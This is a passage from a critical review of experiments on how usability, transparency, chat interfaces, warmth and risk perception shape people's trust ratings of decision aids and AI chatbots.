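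Marquez and colleagues avoided these problems by studying one unfamiliar system, Playbook, a NASA scheduling tool that would let astronauts plan their own working day without waiting for instructions from Earth. Users drag activities onto a timeline, and Playbook highlights any activity that breaks a constraint. Thirty-one participants, most with little experience of scheduling, either built a schedule of 24 activities or rearranged an existing one, and repeated the task nine times. They then completed Jian and colleagues' trust scale and the User Experience Questionnaire.

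Trust was high, averaging 5.94 out of 7, and it correlated with all six scales of the User Experience Questionnaire: attractiveness (0.69), dependability (0.67), efficiency (0.64), stimulation (0.59), novelty (0.51) and perspicuity (0.41), which is how easy the tool is to learn and understand. Trust did not correlate significantly with participants' general tendency to trust automation, their confidence with technology, their scheduling experience or their workload.

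Playbook worked equally reliably for everyone, so its performance cannot explain why some participants trusted it more than others. From this, Marquez and colleagues conclude that usability may play a large part in how people learn to trust a new tool, and they recommend improving usability because it "promotes and maintains user trust". But everyone also used the same interface, so the researchers could not observe how a change in ease of use affects trust. Response habits or skill at the task could have led some participants to give high ratings on both questionnaires. Participants who trusted the highlighting could also have stopped checking the constraints themselves and therefore found the tool more efficient. Some of the correlation between trust and dependability may come from overlapping questionnaire items.

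The order of the correlations is weak evidence against ease of use as the main cause. Perspicuity, the scale closest to ease, had the weakest correlation with trust, while general attractiveness had the strongest. A halo effect or a habit of giving high ratings would fit this order better. However, the correlations come from only 29 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.41 runs from about 0.05 to 0.68, so the order could easily be due to chance. The lack of a correlation with workload is also weak evidence, because the researchers suspect that workload varied too little to reveal one.

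### Changing the advice and the display separately

An experiment that varies the quality of the advice and the quality of the display independently can settle more than these correlations can. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) came close to this with 193 participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. On each of 120 simulated missions, participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone and a boat. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and hazards such as thunderstorms along the route. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and participants could accept it or switch to Plan B. They also had to say whether the information the aid displayed was accurate. After each mission, they learned whether they and the aid had been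 right.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an aid that was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions, counting a mission as reliable only if both the plan and the displayed information were correct. They also varied the display's transparency. The medium-transparency display compared the vehicles and showed the aid's final scores as bars. The high-transparency display added the hazards the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed a score. Participants rated trust and usability at the end of the session.

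Trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 with the more reliable aid and 2.30 with the less reliable one. Transparency had no detectable effect on trust, although it made the aid easier to use. Usability ratings averaged 64.8 out of 100 with the high-transparency display and 60.3 with the medium one. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with the high-transparency display and 18.0 seconds with the medium one, and participants reported a lower workload with the high-transparency display.

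Reliability also changed the usability ratings. They averaged 68.7 with the 90 per cent aid and 56.3 with the 65 per cent aid, although both groups used the same displays. This difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for the improvement in the display. The quality of the advice therefore affected usability ratings more than the change to the display did, as the backwards explanation predicts.

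Part of this effect may be reasonable. The researchers had adapted the System Usability Scale so that participants rated the Recommender, for example on whether it was easy to use. Users have more to check when an aid makes more mistakes, and correct decisions did take longer with the less reliable aid (17.2 seconds, compared with 14.3). Participants could therefore have been reporting real extra effort. But they did not report a significantly higher workload with that aid, so some of the lower usability ratings may reflect annoyance at bad advice. The experiment cannot distinguish the effect of extra effort from that of annoyance.

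Gegoff and colleagues also report a strong correlation between trust and usability across all participants. More reliable advice raised both ratings, so pooling the two reliability groups would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.19, judging by the published means and standard deviations. That part of the correlation is not evidence that ease of use creates trust.

### A study in which transparency raised trust

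A year later, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) reported an experiment with nearly the same task, in which higher transparency raised both trust and usability ratings (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*). They describe the increase in trust as consistent with the results of Gegoff and colleagues, but the earlier experiment found no increase in trust. Several differences between the two studies might explain the disagreement.

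| | Gegoff and colleagues | Tatasciore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 193 | 131 |
| Displays compared | Medium and high transparency | Low and high transparency |
| Displays used by each participant | One | Both, in separate blocks |
| Automation reliability | 65 or 90 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Time limit per mission | 60 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Had to judge the aid's information as well as its plan | Yes | No |
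| Effect of higher transparency on usability ratings | Increase | Increase |
| Effect of higher transparency on trust ratings | None detected | Increase |

The change in the display was larger in the 2024 study. Its low-transparency version showed how much weight the aid gave to each capability, but had no bar graphs and did not show which vehicle the aid rated higher on each capability. The medium display in the earlier study already included both. The time limit may also have mattered, because participants in the earlier study needed 13 to 18 seconds for an average correct decision. A limit of 25 seconds left little time to work through a poor display, so a clearer one would have helped more.

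Participants in the 2024 study rated the aid once after each block, so by the second rating they had seen both displays and could compare them. Some may also have guessed that the researchers expected the fuller display to do better. Participants in the earlier study had no second display to compare theirs with. They also had to look for errors in the aid's information, and a more transparent display makes such errors easier to see, including those that do not affect the recommendation. Seeing more errors could have reduced their trust while the display's ease of use increased it. Neither study varied these features separately, so all of these explanations are guesses.

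The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. In the 2024 study, half the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The more transparent display raised trust by 0.34 standard deviations among participants who did not see this information, but the difference was small and not significant among those who did. Across all participants, the effect was roughly 0.23 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistic. With about 96 people using each display, Gegoff and colleagues had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. Their result rules out a large effect of transparency on trust in their task but is compatible with a modest one.

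Later evidence from the same research group also points to a modest effect. In 2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* again compared fixed low and high transparency and found faster decisions but no improvement in accuracy. When the researchers combined the data from their experiments with this task, higher transparency increased trust, improved accuracy and reduced workload. The combined analysis is better evidence than any single experiment, but it rests on one simulated task.

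Even if transparency reliably raised trust, that would not show that ease of use was the cause. The fuller display gave participants reasons for the advice as well as saving them time, and the reasons alone could have raised trust. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested something close to this using a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. In their first experiment, they told some participants before the task which features of the situation the aid used. Those participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better. Because the explanation came in the instructions, a more convenient screen probably does not account for the result. In the second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence next to its recommendations brought no benefit. The researchers measured compliance rather than rated trust, but the first experiment suggests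 that understanding an aid can make people more willing to accept its advice without any improvement in the interface.

### Success and usability ratings

If good advice raises usability ratings, other kinds of success should too. Kortum and Peres compared System Usability Scale scores with the share of tasks that users completed, in a field study of various products and services and in a laboratory study where they controlled how successful users could be. In both, people who succeeded more often tended to give higher usability scores. The laboratory study is more useful here because controlling success makes it less likely that the correlation arose only because easy products help people succeed.

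Usability ratings follow performance more closely when researchers ask for them after each task than at the end of a test. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) analysed 90 usability tests. Measures of usability correlated at 0.44 to 0.60 when users rated their satisfaction after each task, but at 0.16 to 0.24 when they rated the test as a whole. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, also found generally low correlations in the raw data of 73 studies. Experiments on decision aids usually ask about usability once, at the end, as Gegoff and colleagues did. Such a rating may depend less on how each decision went than on an overall impression, which probably includes trust in the aid.

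People may also respond to how well they think they did. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* reports an experiment with a fictitious patient medical records website. On four consecutive days, 117 participants tried to look up a test result, find out how much a patient owed and make an appointment. Those who used a deliberately awkward version completed about 0.4 of the three tasks correctly per day, compared with about 1.3 for those who used a better version.

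Usability ratings rose over the four days, even for the awkward site, although participants did not become more successful. Participants got no feedback on whether they had found the right page. Over time they gave up on fewer tasks, but often finished on the wrong page instead. The researchers suggest that these participants thought they had succeeded and rated the site higher as a result. Participants also got faster, and shorter task times were associated with slightly higher ratings, so practice may account for some of the increase.

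A borrower, similarly, rarely finds out whether a better loan was available, so her belief that she did well depends largely on her trust in the aid. That belief could then raise her usability rating. In the vehicle experiments, participants received feedback after every mission on how good the advice was, so its actual reliability could shape their ratings of both trust and usability. In a study without feedback, trust could make an aid seem easier to use even if the advice was poor. The usability rating would then be partly a result of trust, which matters when deciding whether to adjust for usability.

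### Changing how an interface looks and works

The main evidence for a halo effect comes from research on attractive interfaces. Most of it measures whether beauty raises usability ratings, not trust ratings, so it tests only whether one favourable impression of an interface can spread to another. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions* traces this research back to Kurosu and Kashimura, who in 1995 asked 252 people to rate 26 screen layouts for a cash machine. Layouts that people found more beautiful also tended to look easier to use, with a correlation of 0.59. Apparent ease was not strongly related to the features that the layouts' designers expected to make a machine easy to use. The participants never used the machines, so they had little but appearance to judge by.

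In 2000, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar let people use such layouts on a computer. Usability ratings after use still depended on how attractive the layout was, and not on how well the simulated machine worked. The researchers suggested that a halo effect, mood, or a general habit of associating beauty with other good qualities might explain this. But participants in the high-beauty group used layouts they had rated as beautiful, and such layouts also tended to look easy to use before anyone tried them, so the later ratings may partly repeat first impressions. Beauty correlated only weakly, and negatively, with ratings of the amount of information on the screen, so people did not simply rate attractive layouts higher on everything.

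Two later experiments varied beauty and usability separately and found no such effect. Tuch and colleagues (2012) built four versions of an online shop. The shop's appearance did not affect how usable people expected it to be before they tried it. After use, people who had struggled with an awkward version rated it less beautiful, apparently because it had frustrated them. In the medical records experiment, an easier-to-use design raised scores on the System Usability Scale, but a more attractive design did not raise them on any of the four days. The attractive version was fairly plain, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 10 against 2.2 for the unattractive one, so a more beautiful site might still have had an effect.

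The medical records experiment also shows that a correlation between two ratings can be misleading. On the first day, usability and beauty ratings correlated at between 0.26 and 0.55 among people who used the same version of the site. But changing one of these qualities did not affect ratings of the other. The researchers suspect that response habits caused the correlations, and such habits could also explain those in the Playbook study.

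Experiments that change an interface and then measure trust are rarer. Zieglmeier and Lehene built two versions of a dashboard where users could see who had accessed their data. The first followed their recommendations for a trustworthy interface, with legible buttons, consistent colours, status messages and a description of the available functions. For the second, they deliberately ignored those recommendations. The median rating for ease of use was 6.5 out of 7 for the first version and 4 for the second, and agreement with "I trust the system" was 5 compared with 3.5.

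One of the largest differences was in ratings of a statement about believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct. The median rating was 5.5 for the better version and 3 for the worse one, even though the dashboard was meant to display records, not give advice. Ratings of the login's security, which was the same in both versions, differed by only half a point. The first result looks like a halo effect, while the second suggests that a halo did not raise every rating equally. But only twelve people took part, and all of them saw the better version first, so comparing the worse version with it could have exaggerated every difference. The researchers also changed many features at once, so the higher trust could have come from the friendlier messages or clearer explanations rather than ease of use.

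Asking people what made them trust an interface is a weaker method, because people often do not know what influenced them. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), 165 people rated how much different parts of an AI-driven medical avatar contributed to trust. Showing its answers as text scored highest, at 4.42 on average. The picture of a hospital behind the avatar scored 4.01, slightly more than the use of information from the hospital's brochures, at 3.89. The hospital logo and the avatar's nurse uniform scored about 3.5. Comparing trust in the avatar with and without the background picture would be more convincing.

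*The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020) provides more direct evidence that an interface can affect judgements that should not depend on it. In a driving simulator study of a partly automated car, the usability and appearance of an in-car interface affected how secure drivers felt. Frison concludes that they did so "wrongly", and that such a car should always show how well its automation is currently performing. Feeling secure is close to trusting the automation, though not the same. Drivers of a partly automated car still have to watch the road, and a pleasant screen that makes them feel safer could make them less watchful.

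However, an easier interface does not always make people more willing to rely on it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very similar to the invented comparison of loan aids. In it, 134 industrial decision-makers used either a dashboard of charts or a chat interface based on a large language model to complete three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The chat reduced mental workload overall and saved time on the simpler tasks, though both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was consistently better for accuracy. Despite the lower workload, participants did not prefer the chat as the sole basis for later decisions.

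This result is evidence against the simple rule that less effort produces more trust, but it does not isolate the effect of ease. The researchers measured intention to rely on the system, not trust itself. Only the chat used AI, which some managers may distrust whatever the interface. The dashboard also kept the data in view, so managers could inspect the figures behind a decision, while the chat gave them answers in sequence. Managers were less able to check those answers, which may have offset any trust the chat gained by being easier to use.

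## Why engagement changes trust ratings

Researchers often expect people to trust a livelier interface more because it is more engaging, but they use "engaging" to mean at least three things. A borrower using a chatbot that recommends loans may enjoy the conversation and become absorbed in it. She may find the chatbot warm because it greets her by name and praises her questions. Or she may think hard about its advice, for example by asking why it didn't recommend a cheaper loan.

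Engagement questionnaires measure only enjoyment and absorption. How long someone uses the chat is poor evidence of either, because it includes the time they spend checking figures and waiting for replies.

### Mood, social cues and the chance to ask questions

Enjoyment could raise trust by improving mood, because a borrower who feels good may take the feeling as a sign that the aid is good. In the video experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, positive mood was linked to trust, which fits this idea, although the systems that performed well could have improved both. If mood is the cause, enjoyment should raise trust in bad advice as much as in good advice, and the effect should fade as the mood passes.

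Warmth could affect trust ratings because we judge other people's intentions partly from their friendliness and attention, and may respond to the same cues from a computer even when we know it is one. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) uses the term "social presence" for the feeling of being with a conversation partner, and cites earlier studies that link it to higher trust in chatbots and a stronger desire to engage with them. In Lee and See's terms, warmth should mainly affect beliefs about an aid's purpose, so a friendly chat might persuade the borrower that the bank means well but not that its calculations are correct.

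Interaction also lets people question and inspect a system. A borrower who asks what would happen if interest rates rose gets evidence that a fixed table may not contain. This should raise her trust in a good aid and lower it in a bad one. In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which users placed more trust in more interactive chatbots, and attribute this to responsive conversation seeming more genuine. Users might equally have trusted those chatbots more because they learned more from them.

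Thinking hard about advice is also tiring, and it can expose mistakes that a less careful user would miss. Either effect could lower the borrower's ratings of the aid, even if the extra thought improves her decision.

### A chat compared with a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the invented comparison of loan aids, except that participants judged applications instead of choosing loans. Each of the 306 participants assessed ten applicants, using eleven features such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in seven of the ten. In a pilot study, people working without the AI were right about 60 per cent of the time.

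One group saw the predictions without any explanation. The other groups could look up five kinds of explanation:

- how a feature such as income affects predictions in general
- which features mattered most for this applicant
- the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- what the AI would predict if the applicant's details were different
- the sequence of steps that led to the prediction

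The dashboard group opened these explanations from tabs. A second group chose them from buttons and menus in a scripted chat. A third group used a similar chat that steered them towards the three features they had named as most important. Since the dashboard and the scripted chat offered the same explanations, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of conversation.

He and colleagues expected the chat to engage people more and so improve their understanding and trust. Unlike many researchers who make this argument, they measured engagement, using the short User Engagement Scale. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although the scripted chat group spent an average of 52 minutes on the study and the dashboard group 34. Some of the extra time was compulsory, because chat users had to view at least two explanations before moving on. Using time to measure engagement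 would have suggested, probably wrongly, that the chat was much more engaging.

Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and either scripted chat. The researchers measured it with three parts of Körber's questionnaire: competence and reliability, understandability and predictability, and general trust. All three interfaces scored higher than the version without explanations, but only on understandability and predictability. That part includes an item on how clear the system's state is, so better displays alone could account for some of the difference.

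Understanding did not differ significantly between these three interfaces either, whether measured by participants' own ratings or by comparing the three features each participant named as most important with the AI's actual ranking. The results show at most a slight tendency towards better understanding and higher trust with the chat, although He and colleagues write in their abstract that it improved both. With about 61 people per group, the study had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so the chat may have had a small benefit that the study missed. People's general tendency to trust automation predicted their trust in the system far better than the interface did, with a correlation of 0.77.

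The researchers later added a fifth group, whose chat ran on the language model GPT-4 and let people type any question.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in the study (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Engagement (out of 5) | 3.15 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.44 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
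| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

Explanations in every format made people follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong. When the AI contradicted a participant's correct answer, those who saw no explanation kept their answer in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent in the dashboard group. Accuracy therefore did not differ significantly between the groups, despite the extra agreement.

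The language model increased over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice. Its users kept their own correct answer in only 11 per cent of cases, significantly less often than dashboard users did. They also identified the AI's most important features less accurately than the other groups with explanations. Yet their trust ratings were, if anything, slightly lower than those groups' ratings, and their engagement scores were not significantly higher. A designer could not have detected the increased over-reliance from either questionnaire.

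He et al. suggest that fluent explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Consistent with this, participants who thought they understood the features better agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.25) but were hardly more accurate (0.05). Measured understanding had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy.

However, the language model changed more than the style of conversation. It rephrased the explanations, and its users saw a different mix of them. For example, they looked up the general effect of a feature 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 times in the scripted chat. They could also ask the chat for an opinion of an applicant. The researchers recruited this group later, so its members may already have differed from the other participants.

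### Making people think about the advice

An interface can offer explanations without making anyone think about them. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of decision support, some designed to prompt more careful thought. The 108 participants, 18 in each group, chose which meal in each of 20 pairs would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. For each pair, they first chose alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's choice and again after receiving one kind of support.

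Three groups got simpler kinds of support, which were a short written explanation, a picture with the foods labelled, and confidence levels for the AI and the participant. A fourth group had to enter their own confidence and their estimate of the AI's, which the study calls "human feedback". A fifth answered questions that the AI generated about the meals. The last group saw a chart of how often they and the AI had been right so far.

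These participants had good reason to be more critical of the AI. It was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 decisions. Participants had first chosen correctly in 203 of those cases, but switched to the wrong answer in 94 of them after seeing the AI's choice. A form of support that lowered trust might therefore have helped.

On a seven-point measure of trust and comfort, the human feedback group averaged 4.19, significantly below the 5.11 of the group with written explanations. Chen and colleagues write that trust was also significantly lower among people who answered the AI's questions. But in their results table, the other low score (4.04) belongs to the performance chart group, and the question group scored 5.24, slightly above the group with written explanations. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so we cannot safely conclude that the questions reduced trust.

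One participant's comment suggests how questions could lower trust. This person found the AI unreliable because it kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate. Chen and colleagues generated the questions from the AI's descriptions of the meals, so answering them could reveal what the AI had misread. Lower trust would then be a sensible response to evidence, not merely a reaction to extra work.

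The human feedback result is less convincing than its significance level suggests. The human feedback group already had the lowest trust before the task, at 4.61 compared with 5.06 to 5.67 in the other groups. Its score on the same measure then fell by 0.33 points, hardly more than the 0.28-point fall among people who received written explanations. The first questionnaire was about AI tools that participants had used before, so it is not a true baseline for the meal aid. Still, with only 18 people per group, the human feedback group may have included less trusting people by chance.

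The two groups with the lowest trust scores also gave the lowest ratings for ease and usefulness, whichever account of the labels is correct. Participants may have trusted the aid less because they thought harder about its advice, or because the extra steps annoyed them. Chen and colleagues inferred engagement from changes between the stages of each decision and did not use an engagement questionnaire, which could have helped separate these explanations.

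The study also does not establish that the questions improved decisions. Chen and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy in their results section, but their discussion describes an improvement and their abstract a possible decline. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues provides better evidence that effort can help, because prompts that made people think more carefully reduced over-reliance.

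### A warmer way of giving the same answer

Warmth is easier to isolate than conversation as a whole, because a researcher can change the tone of an answer and keep its content. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did this in *The Decision to Verify*, in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. For about half the participants, the chatbot's tone was neutral. For the rest, it gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to discuss the topic further.

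Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The warm chatbot did not detectably change whether people checked its answers. Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to consult outside sources.

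The warm chatbot about doubled the odds that people agreed with wrong answers (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9). An increase of one standard deviation in general trust in chatbots had about the same effect. Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflicted, the friendly tone made people favour the chatbot's answer without noticing. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a negative.

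Warmth is more likely to have increased agreement with the chatbot generally than only when it was wrong. The researchers emphasise that the increase was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimated effect for correct answers was nearly as large, with odds about 1.9 times as high, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The warm chatbot had no significant effect on accuracy.

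The warm tone in this experiment affected agreement, but Yazan and colleagues did not test whether it also affected trust ratings. They asked about trust in chatbots in general and used the answers to predict behaviour. They cite another experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, so warmth may affect trust ratings too. Yazan and colleagues did not measure enjoyment or absorption, and the warm tone could have affected agreement through either.

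Warmth may also make a later loss of trust worse. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), participants formed a social connection with a chatbot called Drew, which gave them misinformation. Some learned of the error from Drew and others from a webpage or an expert. One person whom Drew had not corrected said it had probably seemed credible because it was so pleasant. Another came to see the friendliness as a cover for lying. One person who heard the correction from Drew reported losing no trust. These are individual comments, but they suggest that a friendly loan chat could receive high trust ratings straight after a session and unusually low ones once a borrower discovers a mistake.

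### Is chat engaging, easier or more informative?

Making text look like a chat seems to have little effect on trust ratings. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) showed 606 people text excerpts in an interface that resembled ChatGPT or Wikipedia, or as plain text. Ratings of trustworthiness, competence, clarity and engagement did not differ substantially between the interfaces. However, Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversational presentation made information seem more credible than static text and made its errors harder to detect. The wording of an answer may matter more than the interface that displays it.

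People may find prose conversational even when they cannot reply to it. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, showed 345 people the same choice of headphones as search results, an AI-generated summary or a simulated dialogue with a chatbot. Participants rated the summary and the dialogue about equally conversational (3.83 and 3.74 out of 5), and both more conversational than the search results (3.34). But the dialogue made people more likely to see the system as an adviser than the search results did (31 per cent compared with 17 per cent).

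Liu and colleagues also found that people were more confident in their choice when they rated the system as more useful and, to a lesser extent, easier to use. This fits the view that convenience matters, but all the ratings came from one questionnaire, so response habits may have inflated the correlations. The researchers did not measure trust or engagement.

In *User Study on the Trustworthiness, Usability and Explainability*, Zylowski, Sautchuk-Patricio and colleagues (2024) assigned 114 German school pupils aged 14 to 17 to use a careers adviser that was either a questionnaire, a scripted chat or a chat based on a large language model. All three collected information about the pupil and used it in the same way to recommend occupations. The questionnaire and the scripted chat also used almost the same wording, so comparing them shows what a chat format adds.

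The chat format alone did not measurably increase trust. The scripted chat averaged 3.32 out of 5, slightly but not significantly below the questionnaire's 3.48. The language-model chat scored highest, at 3.65, but the researchers report that only its advantage over the scripted chat was significant. Even that result is doubtful, because their test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.04, which would not pass a standard correction for comparing three groups.

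If pupils did trust the language-model chat more than the scripted one, the different information it gave them may be the reason. They rated it significantly better at explaining itself. For example, it often told them why it was asking a question. But among pupils who used it, those who rated its explanations higher did not trust it significantly more. Ease of use and human-likeness are not obvious explanations, because none of the twelve usability ratings differed significantly and pupils rated both chats as almost equally human-like.

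Pupils spent an average of 906 seconds with the language model and 483 with the scripted chat, and typed more than twice as much per reply to the language model. Zylowski and colleagues did not ask the pupils how absorbed or interested they were. The longer sessions could reflect enjoyment, but a chat that keeps asking follow-up questions will take longer even if pupils don't enjoy it.

Two comparisons of chatbots with search engines have the same difficulty, because neither shows that absorption or enjoyment caused the higher ratings. Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people were more satisfied with Bing Chat than with Bing Search across 24 tasks. They put in less effort and felt more successful, but performed no better. In another study, people who used ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. A search engine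 returns a list of sources to compare, while a chatbot returns one finished answer. People may prefer the single answer because it saves work, sounds more certain, or hides the disagreement between sources.

A more convenient interface does not always make people more confident in it. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people generally found a chat more useful than a graphical interface but were no more confident in it. They often could not see how the chat had reached its answers or justify basing a decision on them. Because of this trade-off between convenience and visible evidence, Figliè and colleagues did not predict which interface people would rely on more.

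| Study | What the researchers compared | How they assessed engagement | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Dashboard and chats for explanations | Questionnaire; no significant difference | No significant difference between dashboard and chats |
| *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* | Three appearances for text excerpts | Ratings; no substantial difference | No substantial difference |
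| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of decision support | Changes between decision stages | Lower with human feedback; conflicting reports for AI questions |
| Zylowski and colleagues | Questionnaire, scripted chat and language-model chat | Time and length of replies | Higher for language-model chat than scripted chat |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm and neutral versions of the same answers | Not measured | Not tested as an outcome |
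| Liu and colleagues | Search results, summary and simulated dialogue | Not measured | Not measured |

The two studies that asked participants about engagement found no detectable difference between interfaces in engagement or trust. They therefore cast doubt on whether a chat is automatically more engaging, but they do not show how a more engaging chat would affect trust. Where trust did differ, the researchers had also changed the information people received or the work they had to do.

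## Why perceived risk and benefit move together

Suppose borrowers who use the loan chat trust the aid more, see more benefit in it and consider it less risky than borrowers who use the table do. These may be one finding rather than three, because something that improves people's opinion of an aid can raise their ratings of trust and benefit and lower their ratings of risk. Whether all three ratings change together depends partly on which risk the researcher asked about.

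### Three kinds of risk

The risk of the task is the risk of borrowing money whoever gives the advice, since the borrower could lose her job and fall behind on the payments. The risk of using the aid is harm that could happen whatever it recommends, such as a leak of her salary details. The risk of following one recommendation is that this particular loan is wrong for her, perhaps because its interest rate jumps after two years.

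A new interface can change these risks in different directions. The chat may lead the borrower to type in more personal details than the table asks for, so she could reasonably see more risk to her privacy. If it also explains the interest rate well, she may see less risk in taking the loan it recommends. Suppose her rating of the privacy risk rises from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale, and her rating of the risk of following the advice falls from 5 to 4. A researcher who asks only "How risky is this aid?" might find no difference, because the two ratings average 4 in both versions. Her answer could also rise or fall, depending on which risk she thinks of first.

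Asking people how risky a task is reveals little about how dangerous they think an aid is. For *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map recommended one route, and a human intelligence officer recommended another in a video. The students then rated their trust in each source and answered one question about how risky the situation was. Those who saw more risk trusted the officer more (standardised coefficient 0.23), but perceived risk did not significantly predict trust in the map.

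Pearson and colleagues conclude that people trust other humans more in riskier situations. But all the students faced the same mission, so the study compared students who saw more danger in it with students who saw less. Lyons and Stokes did vary the danger in an earlier experiment, and their participants relied more on the automation when the danger was greater. We can't tell from either result whether people thought following the map was itself risky.

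### The affect heuristic

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that an activity with great benefits may be high or low in risk, but one with few benefits is unlikely to be very risky, because society would ban it if it were. Risk and benefit should therefore be positively related among the activities that remain.

People tend to see less benefit in activities and technologies they consider riskier. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* describes an early study in which people judged motorcycles and nuclear power high in risk and low in benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations low in risk and high in benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, linked this pattern to people's overall evaluation of each activity or technology. People who liked an activity tended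 to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

Finucane and colleagues call this the "affect heuristic". Affect here means a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. A person judges both the risk and the benefit of nuclear power from one feeling about it, instead of estimating how often plants have accidents and then how much their electricity is worth. The idea is close to the halo effect, with risk and benefit as the qualities people judge from a general impression.

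Alhakami and Slovic's result could also have come from deliberate reasoning. When asked about risk, people might subtract the benefits and report what is left. Someone who thinks X-rays do a little harm but save many lives might call them low-risk on balance. This weighing takes time, so people who are hurried should find it harder and rely more on feeling.

In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risk and benefit to society of 23 items, including cars, cigarettes and chemical plants. They randomly assigned 28 of the students to a limit of 5.2 seconds per rating and gave the others no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. The correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the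 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

This supports the affect heuristic, but each correlation came from fewer than 30 people. The result was also less clear when the researchers correlated each student's own risk and benefit ratings. After they left out two extreme items, these correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline significance. Even the students without time pressure took only about 5.5 seconds per rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the others, so the experiment did not test the effect of longer deliberation.

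The second experiment tested whether information about risk alone would change judgements of benefit, and vice versa. Students at the University of Oregon (219, judging by the group sizes) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, all three texts described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, covered its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, but did not discuss its advantages. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

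Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the changes in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75. This correlation overstates how consistent individuals were, because each of the twelve points summarises more than 50 people. A text changed its target rating in the intended direction in only 331 of 657 cases. In 45 per cent of those 331 cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts. In 31 per cent it stayed the same, and in 23 per cent it moved the opposite way.

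### Replications and other explanations

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publicly registering their plan. The correlation between changes in risk ratings and changes in benefit ratings was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. Texts about high risk lowered benefit ratings by an average of 1.01 points, texts about low risk raised them by 0.74, and texts about high benefits lowered risk ratings by 0.62.

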